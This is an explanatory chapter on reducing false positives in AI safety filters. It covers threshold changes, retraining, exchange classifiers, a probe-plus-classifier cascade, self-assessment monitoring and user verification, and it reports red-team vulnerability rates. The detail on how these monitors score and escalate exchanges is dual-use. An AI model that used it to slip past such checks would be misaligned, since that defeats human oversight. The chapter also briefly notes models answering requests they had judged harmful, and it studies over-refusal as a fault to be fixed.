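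## Correcting a filter from its false positives

A company that finds a recurring false positive can change the filter's written rule, its training examples, its threshold, the material it reads, or the people it applies to. A change that fixes one fault may not fix another. If a filter blocks school biology because its rule covers all of biology, more examples written from the same rule will only train it to block school biology more reliably.

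| Cause of the false positives | Remedy | What the remedy does not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Broad written rule | Rewrite the rule, relabel the examples and retrain | Proxies in the examples |
| Learned proxy | Add harmless examples that have the proxy feature | Harmless requests that the rule itself covers |
| Missing context | Let the classifier read more of the conversation | Requests whose purpose never appears in the conversation |
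| Wide safety margin | Raise the threshold | The order in which the filter ranks requests |
| Dual use | Verify who is asking | Blocks on harmless users who can't prove who they are |

Anthropic's August 2026 revision of its biology filter combined a new rule with new examples and cut fallbacks by about 85%. Companies often have to combine fixes because correcting one fault can expose another.

### Rebalancing the examples

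In the constructed chemistry example, 80% of the harmful training answers contained tables, compared with 10% of the 1,000 harmless ones. The team would have to add 3,500 harmless answers with tables to bring the harmless share up to 80%. Adding only 700 would still leave an odds ratio of 4.5. Rewriting 700 of the existing harmless prose answers as tables would also bring the share to 80% (800 of 1,000), with much less work.

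The retrained filter would not help the student whose revision sheet mentioned the dangerous procedure. With a threshold of 90%, the old filter blocked the sheet as a table but passed it as prose. The retrained filter gives tables no weight, so it scores the sheet on the mention alone. That score is 95% in either layout, so the filter now blocks both versions.

On answers like the original examples, the filter would catch 95% of the harmful ones instead of 76%, but it would flag 5% of the harmless ones instead of 0.5%. The team will therefore get more complaints, even though it has removed a real fault. It should next add harmless answers that mention the procedure, so that the filter can learn to distinguish revision notes from instructions. As future work, Cunningham and colleagues propose something similar for Anthropic's filters, using synthetic examples aimed at the intended boundary.

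### A second look before refusing

Anthropic's original answer classifier read the chatbot's answer without the user's request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate request and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the two together. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. On Anthropic's own traffic, the refusal rate then fell from 0.073% to 0.038%, and people paid to attack the filters found about half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt. Changing the threshold alone could not have lowered both figures. But the new system also used a larger model to read answers, so the extra context may not account for all of the improvement.

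The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run. The two-stage filter that Anthropic described in January 2026 reduces this cost by running the expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

1. While Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes an answer, a linear probe computes a weighted sum of the model's internal activations and turns it into a harm score. This costs almost nothing, because the model has to compute the activations anyway. The filter averages the score over neighbouring tokens so that one odd token cannot set it off.
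2. If the score passes a first threshold, the filter sends the exchange to a separate classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.
3. The filter combines the two scores, which are log-odds of harm, as *z* = 0.55 *z*(probe) + 0.45 *z*(classifier).
4. If the combined score passes the final threshold, the filter refuses the exchange.

Suppose the probe gives a harmless chemistry question a score of 2, or an 88% probability of harm, and the classifier gives it −4, or about 2%. The combined score is −0.7, or about 33%. If the final threshold is 50%, the question passes, although the probe alone would have blocked it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* compares this second stage to passing a case to a manager.

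Cunningham and colleagues tested the filter on a month of real traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a filter normally records verdicts without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole filter refused 0.05%, so more than 99% of the escalated exchanges passed.

The second stage is particularly useful for recurring false positives because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. Rankings of attempted jailbreaks also differed more between the probe and the separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, which suggests that the probe and classifier can correct some of each other's mistakes. But both were trained on the same kind of synthetic examples. If the harmful examples contained more tables than the harmless ones, a table could raise both scores, and the second stage would repeat the error.

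The two-stage filter's refusal rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the older design. The 0.05% is often compared with the 0.38% reported for the first version of the filter, and Anthropic describes that change as an 87% drop, but the 0.073% is a fairer baseline because the 0.38% comes from a different study. The reduction in computing is a much clearer improvement, as the two-stage filter needs about 3.5% of the extra computation that the older design did.

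It also seems more resistant to attack, though the evidence is weaker than the hours of testing suggest. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 against the older design. At the old rate, we would expect 3.7 in that many attempts. If attempts were independent, attackers would have about a 12% chance of finding one or none even if the new design were no better.

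Anthropic's summary describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes justified refusals too. With *h*, *c* and *f* defined as before, the refusal rate is

*r* = *hc* + (1 − *h*)*f*.

If a filter refuses 500 exchanges per million, its false positive rate depends on how many of those refusals were correct. If 100 exchanges per million are harmful and the filter catches 95 of them, the other 405 refusals are mistakes and the false positive rate is about 0.04%. If 400 are harmful and it catches 380, only 120 refusals are mistakes and the rate is about 0.012%. The refusal rate is therefore an approximate upper limit on the false positive rate, but we can't tell how far apart the two are without labels for the refused exchanges.

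### Classifiers that read the rule

Anthropic has to produce new examples and retrain these filters whenever it rewrites their constitution. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models released in October 2025, a developer instead supplies a written policy along with the text to judge, and the model reasons about how the policy applies before giving a verdict. To allow school biology, the developer edits the policy and runs the same requests again, without retraining the model.

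An overly broad rule is much easier to diagnose when the filter is a model that follows a written policy. If changing a sentence in the policy reliably lets through a harmless question about giraffes, the old wording caused the block. If the model still blocks the question under a policy that plainly allows it, the fault is in how the model reads or applies the policy. The model's written reasoning can suggest where to look, but it may not accurately describe what produced the verdict.

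General models can be good at this kind of judgement without special training. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* reports that asking them whether a question was harmful worked much better than the specialised commercial filters it tested. The same models often answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful, up to 30% of the time for Claude 3.7, now an old model. A separate check that asks for this judgement can therefore catch harmful questions that the model would otherwise answer.

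Having a model read a long policy for every request is slow and expensive, and OpenAI has noted that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples may do better on a complex risk. A company could use the policy-reading model to label difficult cases, then train a cheaper classifier on those labels to screen ordinary traffic. The cheaper classifier could learn new proxies from the labels, so the company would still have to test it.

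### Self-assessment after the answer

Anthropic has found a way to get a general model's judgement with less computation. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after Claude has answered, asking it to assess the conversation. Claude returns a compact record of whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The conversation is still in the model's working memory, so Claude does not have to process it again.

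On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so if that classifier wrongly flagged harmless virology coursework, self-assessment would get credit for making the same mistake.

A false positive rate of 1% would also be far too high for blocking. If 100 in every million conversations were harmful, catching 78 of them would produce about 10,000 false alarms. According to *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, self-assessment worked poorly for live blocking anyway, reducing attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation each night and sends accounts with several serious flags in a day to its safety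 team.

Grouping flags by account screens out most scattered false positives but not recurring ones. Suppose a person reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If each harmless conversation independently has a 1% chance of being flagged, only about one harmless account in 1,000 will reach the reviewer. A pharmacy student whose conversations each have a 30% chance of being flagged will reach the reviewer about 96% of the time. Reviewers would therefore see many pharmacy students, and if they recorded the subject of each conversation as well as their verdict, they could at least see where the filter was going wrong.

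Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has helped Anthropic improve its other classifiers. Developers could use it to find conversations that the filter would block but self-assessment rates as harmless. Experts could then label these conversations and add them to the training examples, even if the users never complained. This method will miss any false positives that both systems share.

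### When the text cannot settle the matter

Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program handles dual-use requests by checking who the user is, so that professionals can get help the filter would otherwise block.

In the earlier example, 999 vaccine developers and one attacker sent the same question about growing a virus, so the filter had to block all of them or none. Suppose 900 of the developers can pass a verification check and the attacker has a 10% chance of passing. If the filter allows the question only from verified users, it blocks 99 harmless people, compared with 999 if it blocked everyone. The expected number of misses is 0.1, compared with 1 if it blocked no one. Verification achieves this without any change to the classifier.

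The remaining false positives affect people who lack the required credentials, such as students, independent researchers and staff of small laboratories. Verification is also the wrong fix when a filter relies on a proxy. A pupil who asks about giraffes should not need an institutional account to get an answer, and a company that verified professionals first might receive fewer complaints without fixing the problem for everyone else.

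A credential also shows a person's occupation but not their purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. So a company still has to monitor verified users, perhaps with a narrower filter.

### Treating corrections as evidence of intent

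All these remedies require someone to decide what the filter was supposed to do in cases its rule did not foresee. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, studied this problem for robots. They treat the objective a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, given the situations the designer had in mind, rather than as the whole of it. In simplified form,

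P(intention | written objective) ∝ P(written objective | intention) × P(intention).

In an example from "Inverse Reward Design", a designer writes rewards for a robot crossing grass and dirt and does not think about lava. When the robot later meets lava, it can't tell from those rewards whether lava is harmless or disastrous, so it takes a route around it.

A written safety rule leaves similar gaps. Suppose a rule against isolating toxins could express either an intention to stop weapons or an intention to stop all work on toxins, and the two seem equally likely. An authorised reviewer then marks the snake-venom work behind captopril as allowed. If the reviewer would do so with a probability of 95% under the narrow intention and 10% under the broad one, the probability of the narrow intention rises from 50% to

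0.95 / (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%.

One well-chosen correction can therefore settle many cases. A company would learn almost nothing from a correction about high-school algebra, because both intentions allow algebra.

The robot's caution works less well in a filter. Going around the lava takes a little extra time, but a filter that blocks whatever it is unsure about produces false positives. Unless it can request corrections, the uncertain cases will stay blocked.

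Corrections can also mislead a system that cannot represent the reason for them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) examined this problem in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human–Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. For example, if a robot arm represents only a cup's height and tilt, and a person pushes the arm away from a laptop, a simple learner attributes the push to height or tilt and changes the wrong preference. Their method also estimates how well any combination of the known features explains the push, and the robot learns little from the push if none explains it well.

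A team correcting a filter can make the same mistake as the simple learner. Suppose reviewers overturn 200 blocks, most of them on translated texts, but the team's analysis records only subject and layout. If many of the texts concern biology, the team may relax the filter on biology, letting more dangerous requests through in every language without fixing the problem with translations. If the recorded features fit the corrections poorly, the team should look for a missing feature before it retrains anything.

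Both papers concern robots and assume that the person correcting the robot shares its intended goal. But some users of a safety filter would report a justified block as a mistake. A company can use complaints to choose which cases to examine, but an independent reviewer has to label each block as correct or mistaken.

### Fewer complaints from the same filter

The quickest response to complaints is to raise the threshold for blocking. That is the right remedy if the safety margin is wider than the company now thinks necessary, but it does not make the filter better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

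Suppose a filter has scored 10,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones, and one in ten wrongly blocked users complains. The company can raise the filter's threshold from 50% to 70% or 90%, or keep it at 50% and retrain the classifier on better examples.

| Filter | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 50% | 500 (5%) | 5 (5%) | 50 |
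| Original, threshold 70% | 200 (2%) | 15 (15%) | 20 |
| Original, threshold 90% | 50 (0.5%) | 40 (40%) | 5 |
| Retrained, threshold 50% | 50 (0.5%) | 5 (5%) | 5 |

The last two rows have the same number of complaints, but the filter with the higher threshold misses eight times as many harmful requests. A company that judged the repair by complaints would see no difference and would probably prefer the higher threshold because it takes only a minute to set.

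Once a company makes the complaint count a target, Goodhart's law applies to the count as well. It falls if the filter improves, but also if users give up, the complaint form becomes harder to find, or the company fixes only the faults that affect vocal users. If the 250 programmers in the earlier example complained ten times as often as the 250 patients, fixing all the programmers' cases would remove about 91% of the complaints but only half of the mistakes.

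Complaints that continue after a repair can be just as misleading. Constantin quotes an observer's joke, made after the August revision, that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke may reflect a real false positive, but we can't tell from it how often the filter blocks such questions or whether it blocks them less often than before.

### Errors that move

A repair can also remove the errors people noticed and create others elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (Wang, 2026) documents this in a system that draws boxes around signs of disease in photographs of grapevines. For five of the six diseases in the training data, annotators had boxed individual patches of damage. For mosaic virus, which mottles the whole leaf, they had mostly boxed entire leaves. Each box was reasonable by itself, but the annotators had not applied the same standard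 to every disease.

Wang tested the grape disease detection system on 5,156 photographs of cassava, maize and tomato plants, so every box it drew was a false positive. It drew 9,176 boxes and labelled 5,379 of them mosaic virus, although that was the rarest disease in the training data. Wang then tried two repairs, retraining the system from scratch for each.

| Version | Mosaic virus | Other diseases | Total false positives |
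|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,379 | 3,797 | 9,176 |
| Mosaic virus removed from training | 0 | 7,056 | 7,056 |
| Mosaic virus boxes made smaller | 1,805 | 4,166 | 5,971 |

Removing the class eliminated all of its false positives, but about 3,260 new ones appeared under other diseases, offsetting about 61% of the reduction. False positives rose by 51% for grey mould and by 469% for downy mildew. Changing the labels behind the shortcut worked better, although it kept the class. Raising the threshold did not solve the problem either. At 50% confidence, the original system still reported mosaic virus in 1,408 of the photographs.

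Wang also tested whether the large boxes caused the errors. Giving black rot equally large boxes did not attract any false positives to it. Box size therefore affected how many errors the system made, but an unidentified factor determined which disease received them. Each repair was also a single training run, and removing mosaic virus also removed about a tenth of the training images, which could account for part of the difference.

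Safety filters that sort content into several categories could fail in a similar way. If a company dropped a "dangerous chemistry" category after students complained, the students' questions might start to trigger a category for poisons or explosives. In a filter with a single harm score, errors can't move to another category, but the filter can still start relying on a different proxy. When Fomin deleted the shortcut features from the prompt classifier described earlier, other features made up for the loss.

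### Measuring the repair

The requests that prompted a repair are a poor test of it. If the team has added them to the training examples, the new filter may have learned to pass those requests while still blocking similar ones. Even requests kept out of training can make the repair look more effective than it is if the team chose the subjects with the worst block rates. Suppose a filter blocks 5% of harmless requests in each of 100 subjects, and the team tests 100 requests per subject. By chance, the worst subject will probably show about 11 blocks. A second test of that subject will probably show about five, even if the filter hasn't changed.

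A better test uses fresh traffic and measures both error rates at the thresholds the company intends to use. For false positives, experts can label a random sample of everything the filter flags, without knowing which users complained. They should report results by subject, language and type of task as well as overall, so that an improvement for most users does not hide a new recurring false positive. Running the old and new filters on the same traffic would also show which harmless requests only the new one blocks.

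Current traffic will not contain the questions that users have stopped asking. If nurses gave up on a chatbot after repeated blocks, a random sample of this month's flags would contain few of their requests. The company also needs a set of harmless requests from outside its logs, written by people in the affected fields, with some on subjects that no one has complained about.

Missed harm is harder to measure than false positives. If a filter misses five harmful exchanges per million, an expert would have to read about 200,000 exchanges that passed to find one. Companies therefore have to rely largely on artificial attacks and known harmful examples, which resemble ordinary traffic less than the samples they can use to measure false positives.

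In Anthropic's preliminary test, a classifier of questions about nuclear weapons detected 94.8% of the harmful queries and produced no false positives. The data were synthetic, so real coursework might have been harder to classify. A result of zero is also weaker evidence when the test is small. If a filter flags none of *n* independent harmless examples, the upper 95% confidence limit on its false positive rate is roughly 3/*n*. With 100 examples, the true rate could still be about 3%. To show that it was below 0.05%, the team would need about 6,000 harmless examples without a false positive.

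The team has to repeat these measurements, because a company can adjust a filter without changing the name or version of the model it guards. For this reason, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* warns that its block rates describe a single point in time. A useful record would give the date, the filter version, the threshold and the written rule in force, so that the team could trace a later change in either error rate to a change in the version, threshold or rule.
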